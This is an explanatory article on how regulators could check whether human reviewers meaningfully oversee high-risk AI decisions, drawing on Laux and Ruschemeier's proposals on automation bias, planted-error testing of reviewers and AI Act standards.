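IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for reviewing decisions, but not whether that person examines them.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a single decision can usually prove automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of oversight instead, including what information overseers received and when they made each decision. Very short review times, such as an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, can show that meaningful review was impossible. Longer times prove little, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

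A regulator could also ask for caseloads, training records and records of what happened when reviewers objected. If managers overrule most of a reviewer's objections without giving reasons, she may have little authority in practice. But none of these records measures how many errors she catches.

An organisation could measure this by adding cases with known errors to the reviewer's queue. If the system errs in 1 per cent of cases, someone would have to recheck about 10,000 ordinary decisions to find 100 errors. Planting 100 errors is much less work. Spread over 50 days, they would make up only 0.5 per cent of the cases of a reviewer who handles 400 a day, so they would probably not make her unusually alert. The organisation would have to ensure that no planted error affected a real person.

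Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch seven out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 per cent. The regulator should also ask how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

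Testing reviewers with planted errors works only when people agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which does not simply adopt the provider's threshold. A regulator could still test whether reviewers notice factual mistakes, such as a qualification the system missed, but this would not show whether they recognise unfair decisions.

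Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to consider it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of known causes of automation bias and remedies for it. Regulators could then reserve testing for systems whose errors do the most harm. They would need to repeat the tests while the system is in use, because a test before release cannot show whether reviewers will still check the system's output after months without a visible error.
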